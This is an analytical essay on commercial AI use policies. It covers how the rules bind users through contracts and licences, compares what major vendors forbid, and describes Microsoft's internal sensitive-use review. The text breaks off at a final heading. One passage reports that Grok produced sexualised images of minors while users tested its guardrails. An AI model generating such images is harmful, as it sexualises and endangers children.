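# Use policies for commercial AI products: what vendors forbid, how they decide disputed cases, and whether self-governance is enough

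## What is a use policy, and whom does it bind?

A use policy is the set of rules that a vendor, the company that develops an AI model or product, publishes on what people may and may not do with it. It is also called a usage policy or an acceptable use policy. OpenAI has one for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, and Google for Gemini. The rules forbid acts that are crimes almost everywhere, such as making sexual images of children, as well as lawful activities that a particular vendor does not want its product used for, such as political campaigning.

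Websites, cloud hosts and public libraries had rules of this sort long before AI products did. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) says one of the closest parallels is libraries' rules for their 3D printers, some of which forbid printing guns and swastikas. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers of foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks) and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Twenty-six of the developers explicitly prohibited harassment or abuse, but only seven explicitly prohibited surveillance.

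Suppose a user gives Claude links to Ruth Adler's public posts and photographs, and asks it to work out where she spends her weekdays and report any change. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to track people without their consent, whether by monitoring their movements and online activity live or by analysing data already collected. The request therefore breaks the rule unless Adler has agreed to it. The consequences depend on whether the user accepted the rule, and from whom.

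### How a published rule becomes an obligation

For a hosted product, one run on the vendor's or a partner's servers, the vendor puts its use policy into the terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that includes the use policy, and a person accepts them by using Claude. This gives the vendor a contractual claim against anyone who breaks the policy and, more useful in practice, the power to close their account.

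Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the November 2025 consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six made the user solely responsible for the model's inputs and outputs, and let the company suspend or terminate access for a breach. None explained which breaches lead to suspension and which to termination. Pandit and colleagues think such terms are potentially unfair under EU consumer law, since the user cannot see or control how the model produces an output. That objection is strong when an innocent question yields a forbidden answer, but weaker for someone who sets out to follow Ruth Adler, because that user chose the purpose.

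Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them outside the vendor's control, so the vendor has no account to close. It has to put the rule in the licence, the document that gives permission to copy and use the model. The research coalition BigScience released its language model BLOOM this way, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists surveillance among the uses that such licences prohibit. A person who runs a model with that clause at home and uses it to track Adler breaks the terms of the licence.

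Most open-weight models carry no clause restricting their use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, in January 2026. Of these, 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had a use policy. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that, of nearly 650,000 models with any licence, 12.1% had one that restricted use and 61.5% had a standard open-source licence.

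Standard open-source licences and use rules fit together badly. Apache 2.0, by far the most common licence in the sample of 500, grants broad and unconditional rights, requires no act of acceptance, and lists exhaustively the conditions for passing the work on, so a restriction on use has nowhere to attach. Alibaba nevertheless publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which it releases under Apache 2.0, and Chae and colleagues found no reference to that policy in either the licences or the model cards. Even if Alibaba objects to the tracking of Adler, a person who does it with a downloaded copy of Qwen has probably broken no promise to Alibaba. There is a deeper doubt as well. Open-source licences rest on copyright, copyright requires a human author, and no court has settled whether the parameters of a trained model qualify. (Nor can the vendor usually see what people do with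 a downloaded copy.)

### Down the chain, from vendor to end user

Many people who use a model never deal with the company that made it. For example, a firm might sell recruiters a research assistant built on Claude. The firm is a deployer, meaning that it builds a vendor's model into its own service. It gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many vendors. A recruiter using the assistant types in Adler's name and asks for her movements.

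**Vendor and reseller.** The agreement between Anthropic and AWS is private, and Klyman found it unclear how far such contracts alter a vendor's public policy. OpenAI publishes its condition in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, which require a platform to get OpenAI's review and approval before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A business that only builds a model into an application doesn't need this approval, though until November 2022 OpenAI required such businesses to register each application.

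**Deployer and vendor.** Claude's rule binds the recruiting firm directly, even though the firm uses the model through AWS. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude there, and a business that uses the model accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. The August 2025 version of those terms allows "Customer and its Users" to use Claude only in compliance with the Usage Policy. The firm must answer reasonable questions about who it is and what it does with the model, and Anthropic may suspend its access if any one of its users breaks the policy. The firm must also indemnify Anthropic, so if Adler sued Anthropic over the tracking, the firm would have to defend the case and pay any judgment, unless the claim arose from Anthropic's own misconduct. The contract limits most claims to twelve months' fees, but that cap does not apply to the indemnity.

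**Deployer and reseller.** AWS's *Responsible AI Policy* (2025) forbids customers to violate the privacy of others, "including unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification", and AWS's *Service Terms* (2026) extend that policy to third-party models. Following someone's public posts may be lawful in a given country, in which case AWS's rule allows it, but Anthropic's rule still forbids it without the person's consent. The recruiting firm has agreed to both rules, so it must follow the stricter one. If it used a Qwen model on Bedrock instead, it would face AWS's narrower ban and none from Alibaba, because AWS sells Qwen itself and attaches only the model's open licence.

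AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) makes the firm responsible for its end users' compliance. If the firm learns that a recruiter has broken the rules, it must suspend that recruiter at once. AWS may also suspend either of them.

**End user and deployer.** The recruiter has signed nothing with Anthropic. Anthropic says its policy covers the end users of products that integrate Claude, but a contract ordinarily binds only those who agree to it, so the firm has to write the rule into its own terms. The software company Hyland does this by reference. Its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) subject any model it supplies through Bedrock to the terms of AWS and the model's vendor. A customer whose Hyland product ran on Claude would have to follow two links to find the ban on tracking, which is little notice for a rule that can lead to someone losing a service. Anthropic has required clearer notice for its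 own workplace product. An archived version of its *Service Specific Terms* obliges the employer to tell staff that the Usage Policy applies to them.

The recruiter therefore answers to the firm, and the firm answers to both AWS and Anthropic. Vendors differ in how they enforce their policies against a deployer's users. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (2025) let OpenAI ask a business customer to suspend an offending user's account, and suspend the account itself if the customer was slow. Adler is not a party to any of the contracts, so the ban on tracking protects her only if one of the companies notices the breach and chooses to act. Any right of her own would have to come from privacy or harassment law.

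The public policy may also differ from the terms that bind a given customer. Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants exceptions to named partners. Klyman warned, in a shorter post with the same title as his paper, that private terms leave regulators and the public believing that limits apply when the vendor and its customer have already waived them.

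### Four documents that are not use policies

Only the use policy sets rules for the customer. Vendors publish several other documents about what their models should and should not do, and news reports often confuse them.

| Document | What it covers | Applied to the request about Adler |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy | What customers may do with the product | The user may not track her without her consent |
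| Ethical principles | The company's aims | Respect for privacy is a reason to have the rule, but settles no case |
| Model specification or constitution | How the model should behave | Whether the model should help, refuse or ask about the purpose |
| Safety framework | When a model is too dangerous to release, or needs stronger protection first | Usually no bearing: the concern is catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons |
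| Model card | What the model is, how it performed in tests, and which uses its developers did not intend | A warning that the model is unsuitable for surveillance would inform a developer and bind nobody |

The model specification is the document most easily confused with the use policy, because vendors often train a model to refuse what the policy forbids. Klyman notes that the policy governs the user's conduct while the specification governs the model's, and that the specification usually goes further. For example, many developers train models to be polite but do not forbid customers to write rudely. In the Adler case, if the user falsely claims that she has consented, the model may help as its makers intended, but the user has still broken the policy. A refusal does not prove that the user broke the policy, either. Anthropic notes that running into one of its automatic blocks does not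 by itself indicate a violation.

In the Hugging Face sample, 498 of the 500 models had a model card of some kind, nearly five times the number with a use policy. If a card lists a use as "out of scope", that is advice, which developers are free to ignore.

### Dual use

The term "dual use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. In use policies, it more broadly describes requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, depending on who makes them and why. The same question about Adler's weekdays, word for word, might come from a process server with court papers to deliver, a reporter checking whether an official turns up for work, a worried brother, or a former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away.

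A vendor can base a rule on something other than purpose, as Anthropic does with consent. Such a rule is comparatively simple to apply, but it restricts the process server as well as the stalker. A vendor can also exempt whole activities. Anthropic's section on surveillance exempts journalism only if it does not serve a purpose that the same section prohibits, so on a plain reading the exemption permits nothing that the section would otherwise forbid. A third option is a verified-access programme, in which the vendor checks a user's identity and purpose and then loosens the product's safeguards. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions after a similar inquiry, and these cover only the approved partner, use and conditions. These checks take time and money, and they require facts that the conversation with the model does not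 contain.

### From self-governance to external oversight

Self-governance means that a company writes, interprets and enforces its own rules. External oversight means supervision by a body that the company does not control and that can compel it, such as a regulator, court or legislature. Many arrangements have only one of these features, independence from the company or the power to compel it, or only part of one.

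Industry codes are joint promises by several companies. Governments have sponsored some of them, including the G7's code of conduct, Canada's code, and the White House's voluntary commitments, under which companies agreed to report appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models. Klyman points out that none of these codes recommended binding restrictions on risky uses. An outside advisory board consists of people who do not work for the company. Its members may well hold independent views, but the company usually picks them and may decline their advice.

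Company rules have more force when a regulator can act on them. A consumer-protection agency, for instance, may treat a broken public promise as deception. Legislators can also build on use policies directly, and the extent to which they have done so varies widely. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but in Klyman's reading it does not require providers to enforce them. China's 2023 interim measures require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or cutting off service. Regulatory guidance in 2024 then specified 31 risks for providers to guard against, so the state now sets much of the content of the rules that Chinese providers enforce.

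The Chinese case shows why a single scale is too crude. Any system of use rules involves three tasks, which different bodies can perform. Someone must write the rule, which for Adler means drawing the line at consent or at legality. Someone must decide doubtful cases, such as whether a public post amounts to consent to having a machine map her week. And someone must enforce the decision by closing an account or ending a contract.

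Under its own policy, OpenAI writes the rules, monitors use, withdraws access, and hears appeals from anyone who thinks it made a mistake. It also reviews proposed exceptions, weighing the partner, the use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Business contracts can let an outsider decide a dispute. Anthropic's commercial terms on Bedrock send disputes that the parties cannot settle to an arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin, who could in principle rule on whether the recruiting firm broke the policy. Either the firm or Anthropic can ask for that ruling, but Adler cannot.

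## What do the main vendors forbid, restrict and allow?

The rules on following Ruth Adler through her public posts depend on the product. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking people without their consent, much as Anthropic's does. Microsoft forbids "ongoing surveillance" using anyone's personal data without that person's valid consent. OpenAI forbids customers from monitoring or profiling people's "private or sensitive information" without authorisation, but public posts may be neither private nor sensitive. The company behind the chatbot Grok, long known as xAI, calls itself SpaceXSI in its policy. That policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) forbids stalking and infringements of privacy but has no general requirement of consent, so a user could argue that it allows quiet observation from public sources.

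These policies vary widely in age. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November 2026, OpenAI's on 20 November and SpaceXSI's on 14 August. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* dates from 1 April 2025. Google last changed its policy on 17 December 2024, when, according to *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it simplified the language without adding rules. Meta writes a separate policy for each product. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers one family of open-weight models, and another policy covers the Model API, through which businesses reach Meta's hosted models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such documents, recorded the API's terms of 5 August 2026. Klyman recorded the rules of the French vendor Mistral and the Chinese vendors Baidu and DeepSeek as they stood in April 2024.

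### Bans, conditions and approvals

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXSI all forbid sexual content about children, support for terrorism, and malicious hacking. Few of their bans are absolute, though. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, and as worded, these exceptions apply to its entire policy.

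Vendors allow some other uses only if the customer meets a condition, most commonly that a person reviews decisions about people's jobs, credit, housing or health. Anthropic now has a similar rule for machinery. If Claude runs a crane or an infusion pump without human approval of each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and a controller independent of the model must set the limits on force or dose. A business that offers a Claude chatbot to the public must also tell people that they are talking to an AI.

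A few uses need the vendor's approval in advance. OpenAI requires it for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this rule as bringing existing principles into the policy. Microsoft offers its "limited access services" only to registered customers it has approved, and customers need its approval to identify people by face or voice. Anthropic's public policy has no such list of sectors. It requires prior authorisation for some technical acts, such as deliberately breaking the model's safeguards, and leaves government work to negotiated contracts.

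| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No design, production, testing or targeting; no illegal trade | No development, procurement or use | No clause by name; bans violence and illegal acts | No clause by name; bans harm and threats of violence | Bans biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Surveillance and biometrics | No tracking without consent, live or from stored data | No live biometric identification in public; no face databases without consent | No tracking without consent | No persistent tracking without consent; identification by face or voice needs approval | No stalking, doxing, espionage or breach of privacy |
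| Law enforcement | No decisions or suggestions on whom to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence | Approval needed for any purpose | No clause by name | No facial recognition for US state or local police | No clause by name |
| Sexual content | No explicit content | No sexual violence or non-consensual content | No explicit content, with possible exceptions such as art | No erotic content; no erotic or romantic chatbots | No sexual images of real people |
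| Licensed advice | A qualified person must review it | Tools that advise others need a licensed professional's involvement | No misleading claims of expertise | No clause by name; oversight of consequential decisions | Users must obey the rules of regulated industries |
| Minors | No sexualisation, even in fiction; extra duties for products that serve minors | No sexualisation; also bars promoting diets and dangerous challenges to minors | No content relating to child sexual abuse | No sexualisation, whether or not the law forbids it | No sexualisation or exploitation |
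| Deception | No fake accounts, reviews or networks of sites; no bots posing as human | No deceit, fraud, spam or impersonation | No fraud, and no impersonation meant to deceive | No simulated politicians, even with their consent | No deceptive impersonation, forgery or removal of watermarks |

### What the wording lets through

Vendors differ on whether a licensed gun shop may use their products to compare wholesalers of hunting rifles. OpenAI forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons. Read literally, that covers the shop, and also a customer who asks how to hold the rifle steady. Anthropic forbids buying and selling weapons only when it is illegal, so the shop may use Claude. The rifle's manufacturer may not, because Anthropic bans the design, production and testing of weapons, even when lawful. The manufacturer could probably use Grok, because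 SpaceXSI names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons, along with a general ban on "critically harming" human life. Google has no weapons clause and would have to rely on its rules against violence and illegality.

A ban on designing weapons does not cover the use of finished ones. Anthropic prohibits most such use through separate bans on operating software for targeting, fire control and engagement, and on "battlefield management", which it lists under surveillance. None of these bans mentions supply, so an army could apparently use Claude to schedule its fuel trucks without approval, whereas it would need OpenAI's approval for the same work.

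Vendors' rules on surveillance and reading emotions differ in scope. OpenAI bans remote biometric identification only when it happens in real time in public spaces, so the ban doesn't cover a shopkeeper who searches last month's recordings for a face, though other privacy rules may. Anthropic's ban on tracking has no such limit. OpenAI's rule on reading emotions covers only workplaces and schools. Anthropic's covers every setting but exempts medical uses, safety uses and analysis that people have agreed to. Microsoft's has no exceptions. A film studio that scores a test audience's facial expressions with the audience's consent would therefore break Microsoft's rule on emotion but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

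OpenAI also restricts police work by its purpose, while Anthropic restricts it by task. OpenAI requires approval for any law enforcement use, even if an officer only wants to summarize a new statute. An approved agency may then do things that other customers may not, subject to OpenAI's principles on human judgement and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's public policy prohibits anyone from using Claude to make or suggest a decision to arrest someone, but police can use it for legal research without approval. Microsoft's rule covers only facial recognition, which it bars for state and local police in the United States. That ban does not extend to federal agencies. Police in other countries are barred only from running live facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras or patrol car cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

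The vendors differ most on sexual content. Anthropic forbids any depiction of sex acts and makes no exception for literature, so a sex scene in a novel breaks its rule. Google forbids content made for pornography or sexual gratification but may make an exception for art. Microsoft also forbids romantic chatbots, including companion apps that never become explicit. OpenAI forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual content involving minors. Its policy does not forbid erotica about consenting adults, though the model may still decline to write it. Klyman found that Meta and Mistral had similarly narrow rules in 2024, prohibiting sexual content only if it related to prostitution or sexual violence.

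The rules also depend on who sells the model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and applies its own content rules to all of them. A publisher of adult fiction can therefore comply with OpenAI's policy when using a model bought from OpenAI but break Microsoft's rules when using the same model through Azure.

SpaceXSI forbids undressing real people in images or showing them in an intimate or sexual context, but this rule does not cover invented adults. Grok has had a "spicy" mode without the usual protections on adult content since July 2025, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. Around the turn of the year, Grok produced sexualised images of minors. The company's policy already prohibited these images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), so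 better wording would not have prevented them. The company responded with a technical block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

OpenAI has narrowed its rule on licensed advice. The October 2025 version restricted "tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, as quoted at the time by Practice Source, a website on legal practice. Read strictly, it stopped a tenant from asking ChatGPT what to do about her own eviction notice. The November 2026 version applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, so the tenant can now ask, but a company that sells an eviction-advice bot still needs a lawyer's involvement. SpaceXSI's clause is less clear. Its examples of operating unlawfully in a regulated industry include using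 Grok to "receive advice" about securities, which presumably doesn't cover a private saver asking about a bond fund.

The vendors all forbid sexual content involving children, but they differ in how far their rules go beyond the law. Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local age of majority, and its ban covers fiction and roleplay. Microsoft's ban applies "whether or not prohibited by law". OpenAI also forbids non-sexual harms, such as promoting unhealthy diets to teenagers or shaming their bodies.

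The rules on deception differ mostly over intent and consent. Four of Google's five clauses on misleading activity apply only to someone who acts "in order to deceive". Microsoft forbids simulating a politician's voice or image even with the politician's agreement, so a mayor can't use its services to greet residents in five languages with a clone of her own voice. Google's rule would allow the recording because nobody is deceived, and Anthropic's would too if she labelled it as synthetic.

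Anthropic rewrote its rules on deception most heavily in 2026. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* explains that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites, and that the bans on this were spread across several sections. The new section collects these bans and extends them to networks of sites that pose as independent sources to influence search engines and other AI systems.

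### The rules in 2024, and what has changed since

Klyman's study gives a baseline from the policies of 30 developers as they stood on 18 April 2024. Klyman read the policies line by line, drawing the categories of prohibited use from the policies themselves instead of from a theory of harm, and then checked every line against the complete list of 127 categories. A policy scored 1 for a category if it explicitly prohibited that use in nearly identical language, and 0 otherwise.

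The policies varied widely in length. Anthropic's had 69 of the prohibitions, OpenAI's and that of the Canadian company Cohere had 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. A short policy is not necessarily permissive, because all 30 prohibited illegal content in general terms. Only 21 named child abuse material, but that general ban would cover it in the other nine. Klyman points out that 26 named misinformation, and takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that company lawyers see less need to name something that is already a crime almost everywhere.

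Open-weight developers had slightly more prohibitions on average than closed ones (24.5 against 20), although they have far less power to enforce them. Klyman suggests several reasons for the higher average: many open-weight developers reuse a standard licence with a long list of restrictions, the average excludes those with no policy, and a developer gives up little by adding a rule it can't enforce.

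Klyman measured fragmentation by comparing each pair of policies by the share of the 127 categories on which they agreed, meaning that both prohibited a use or neither did. Anthropic scored below 0.6 against each of the six other developers whose models AWS distributed, including Amazon. The measure favors short policies, since two developers with ten prohibitions each and none in common would still score 0.84. But length can't explain all of Anthropic's result. Meta had 44 prohibitions, and a score below 0.6 means it shared at most 31 of them with Anthropic, so Meta prohibited at least 13 things that Anthropic did not. AWS therefore could not have satisfied both companies by applying only the longer list. Some of the 13 may be differences of phrasing, because two bans on much the same conduct could count as separate categories if the words differed enough.

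Vendors have since tightened some rules and loosened others. xAI released its open-weight model Grok-1 in 2024 without a use policy, but Grok now has one. OpenAI reportedly deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 and now asks to review national security work instead.

Vendors have also relaxed their rules on automatically published text. In 2021 OpenAI did not allow customers to build tweet generators. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 forbade posting its model's output automatically anywhere that more than 100 people might see it, and four other developers in Klyman's sample had similar bans. Anthropic used to classify such publishing as high-risk and require human review and a notice that AI had written the text. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the company's September 2025 and November 2026 policies clause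 by clause and found that the later one dropped both this category and a blanket ban on using personal data to target individual voters. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning altogether. Anthropic describes most of its changes as clarifications, but these two give customers permission they did not have before.

### Clauses that protect the vendor's business

Some prohibitions mainly protect the vendor from competitors. The most important concerns distillation, training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which lets a developer copy abilities that someone else paid to create. Klyman found that six of the 30 developers, including Anthropic and Meta, explicitly banned training on their models' outputs. Another 16 banned using the model to build a competing service, which in effect bars rivals from distillation too. The remaining eight, including Mistral, had no explicit ban on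 training on outputs and no ban on building competing services.

By the end of 2026 the clauses had become more detailed. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their outputs to produce training material for any model intended as an alternative to its own. The ban covers training data, practice tasks, scoring guides and the simulated environments in which models learn by trial and error. It also covers less direct help, such as ranking another model's answers or filtering its data, and it applies to contractors who do this work for someone else, even if they never train a model. Customers may still use OpenAI's models for research, software development, and testing and comparing models. OpenAI calls the new text a clarification of existing restrictions.

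OpenAI justifies the rule on safety grounds, saying that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That risk is real, but the ban addresses it poorly. It bars a rival with excellent safeguards from training on OpenAI's outputs but allows a developer with no safeguards to do so if its model doesn't compete with OpenAI's. In OpenAI's favour, competing models are likely to be the most capable, and missing safeguards matter most in those models. Even so, a rule designed only for safety would depend on the new model's safeguards rather than on whether it competes.

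Suppose that a delivery company has an AI model label 10,000 photographs of damaged parcels and trains a small sorting program on the labels. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorisation, so the company would need permission, even though it competes with no AI vendor. OpenAI's ban would not apply. Nor would Meta's, which, in the terms that ConductAtlas recorded, covers only models that compete with Meta's and the systematic collection of outputs for building them. SpaceXSI forbids using Grok to develop "machine learning models or any products or services that compete" with it, and the grammar leaves open whether the sorting program must compete before the ban applies. Another line in the same policy forbids distilling outputs at all. (Google once went further still. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service*, as they stood in 2023, barred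 customers from developing machine learning models with its services, full stop.)

Vendors have also added more rules on resale. Besides OpenAI's approval rule for platforms, Anthropic bans services that route customers' requests through consumer subscriptions, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that in September 2026 Meta barred resale through aggregators without written permission. These clauses protect the vendor's prices, but they have a better safety case than the bans on distillation, because a vendor that can't tell who is using its model can't enforce its other rules.

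### Where the rules follow the law, and where they go further

More than 40 of the 127 prohibitions in Klyman's study concerned content that may be illegal, such as fraud, malware and defamation. In those areas the use policy adds a contractual penalty to an existing legal one. The laws a policy follows depend on where the vendor operates. Baidu and DeepSeek forbade users to generate content that subverts state power, undermines national unity or damages the "honor and interests of the state". Klyman traces this wording to the Chinese government's safety requirements. An essay that a French newspaper would readily print could break both policies.

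Many other rules in the policies restrict lawful conduct. Licensed arms makers can't use Claude to design weapons, adults can't use it to write erotica, and OpenAI forbids real-money gambling even where it is legal. Anthropic's 2026 revision also prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, a rule that does not concern harm to people. Commercial clauses restrict lawful conduct too. SpaceXSI puts its ban on competing products under the heading "Comply with the law", although no law generally forbids competing with SpaceXSI.

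Some vendors base rules on one jurisdiction's law but apply them to customers everywhere. Microsoft designed its code of conduct to align with regulations such as the EU's AI Act, and several of OpenAI's bans, including those on emotion recognition at work and on predicting crime from a person's profile alone, closely resemble bans in that Act. A vendor that puts such rules in a worldwide policy extends them by contract to countries that never passed them, and can remove them just as easily. According to Somantix Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, a newsletter item on companies' terms, Meta copied six of the EU's prohibitions into the global rules for its AI products, among them bans on social scoring, predictive policing and scraping faces from the internet. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported that Meta had since removed all six, cutting its list of prohibited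 activities from 14 to 8. People in countries without a similar law lost whatever protection Meta's terms had given them, while the Act still covers Europeans.

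## How does a company decide whether to allow a doubtful use?

Several of the rules described above let the vendor decide case by case. A police force needs OpenAI's approval to use its models for law enforcement, and a shop that wants to recognise customers by their faces needs Microsoft's. Vendors must also decide on their own plans, such as a new product for hospitals or a bid for a military contract. Their use policies are little help there because they bind only customers.

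Microsoft decides many doubtful cases through a sensitive-use review, an internal check of proposed uses that could seriously affect people's rights, safety or opportunities. The company has run this review since 2017 and has published more about it than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have about their own procedures.

### What Microsoft's staff have to report

Suppose the recruiting firm from the earlier example asks Microsoft to build its research assistant, with a feature that tracks candidates such as Ruth Adler through their public posts. Under the rules in Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, employees must report an AI use for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The 2026 report keeps the same three criteria.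 The tracking feature could cost Adler a job and it intrudes on her privacy, so the Microsoft salesperson must report it.

The criteria come from Aether, a committee on AI ethics that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded in 2016 with the researcher Eric Horvitz. *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, calls them remarkably stable, but its threshold is a "significant probability" of harm, while in the annual reports it is enough that a foreseeable use could cause harm. A salesperson who expected the recruiting firm to use the tracker sensibly would not have to report the case under the history's wording, but would under that of the annual reports.

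Either way, the review depends on an employee recognising the problem, and that employee may want the sale. Microsoft trains its sellers to apply the criteria. In a separate review of generative AI products, it has begun to rely less on staff judgement. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software assigns requirements based on the answers. That should catch honest mistakes, but it can't do much about a salesperson who deliberately misdescribes the tracker as "candidate research".

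Microsoft distinguishes sensitive uses, which go to reviewers who may have to devise a rule, from restricted and unsupported uses. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines the latter two categories. Restricted uses are those on which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has already placed specific limits, typically on development or deployment. For example, when the EU banned social scoring and several other practices, Microsoft created matching restricted uses and told its sales staff not to sell general-purpose products for them, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones for which Microsoft did not design or test the product, or which it advises customers to avoid. Ranking employees with a tool built to summarise meetings might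 be one. An unsupported use may lead only to a warning in the product's documentation.

### From a report to a decision

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training module for other organisations, follows one request from start to finish. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses through a central reporting tool. The case then went to a Responsible AI Champ, a colleague who promotes the company's AI rules in one part of the business and links it to the central staff.

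The Champ investigates a case with the Office of Responsible AI and the team that wants the project, and looks for past decisions on similar ones. If an earlier decision gives enough guidance, the case doesn't need to go higher. This one went to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group, which decided on each purpose separately. It refused to support use in traffic stops because facial recognition makes mistakes in uncontrolled settings, more often with women and minorities, and a mistake at the roadside can end in a wrongful arrest. It allowed the prison uses as a proof of concept, provided that people kept control of the system and that the agency trained its staff, exchanged feedback with Microsoft, and returned to the company before using the system for anything else. Microsoft explained its objections to the agency, which gave up the traffic-stop project.

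Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* appears to describe the same decision. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras during patrols, calling the use "premature". Microsoft's public code of conduct now bans this use by police everywhere, so a decision about one customer may well have become a general rule. The code's broader ban for state and local police in the United States might now rule out the prison uses too, depending on who runs the prison.

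Microsoft has since moved the review from Aether to the Office of Responsible AI, whose Sensitive Uses team now runs it. The team's members have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law and international relations. They take particularly high-impact cases to a Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists from the company's research, policy and engineering organisations.

According to the training module, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on novel, high-impact cases. The Aether history adds that leaders often received several options, with the trade-offs of each. So on the hardest questions, the reviewers gave advice, and an executive could choose a different answer without breaking any rule.

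### What a review changes

Most of the reviews that Microsoft has described in detail concern its own products. One review, described in the 2025 report, covered Smart Impression, a tool for radiologists. A radiologist's report on a scan includes an "impression", a summary of the significant findings and recommendations that guides the patient's later care. Smart Impression drafts this summary from the radiologist's findings. Reviewers identified a risk that the draft would not match those findings, for instance by mentioning one that the radiologist had not made or leaving out where in the body a finding was.

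The Sensitive Uses team set requirements, and the product team designed the tool to meet them. Smart Impression is off by default. A radiologist has to ask for a draft, by button or voice command, and can't file it in the patient's record without reviewing and signing it. Microsoft first tried the tool with more than 100 radiologists, who generated 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits.

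Those figures measure acceptance rather than accuracy, since a radiologist who signs a faulty draft without reading it has also accepted it unchanged. Microsoft says that reviews of health products often look for ways to reduce this kind of over-reliance. The product team tested the drafts for discrepancies with the help of practising radiologists. Those results would be better evidence, but the case study doesn't include them.

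Agents need different conditions because they take actions as well as write. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft released widely in June 2026, sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. After its review, Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in their first instructions. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance.

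The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, compared with 300 in 2023, and has handled over 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the latest cases involved agents or similar automation. Nearly 30%, or roughly 130, were systems that Microsoft was building for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and the life sciences.

These numbers measure the reviewers' workload but not how strict they are. Microsoft's account of the review gives no count of refusals or of projects approved only in a narrower form. The company has confirmed that refusals happen, since the training module mentions projects that teams were advised to abandon. But five case studies of sensitive-use review in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports all end with a release.

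A low refusal rate would not prove that the review is weak. Staff who know the precedents may not submit hopeless projects, and a customer may withdraw after hearing the objections, as the police agency did in the traffic-stop case. Anyone counting refusals would have to decide whether to include such withdrawals. But outsiders can't tell how strict the review is without figures.

The review also covers only what Microsoft develops or deploys. If the recruiting firm built the tracker on its own with a model from Microsoft's cloud, no Microsoft employee would be working on the project and the firm would have no duty to report it. The firm would still have to follow the code of conduct. In 2024 it would also have had to register and attest to an approved use before it could get OpenAI's models through Azure, but the reliability of that attestation would have depended on the firm.

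### OpenAI drops prior approval, then restores some of it

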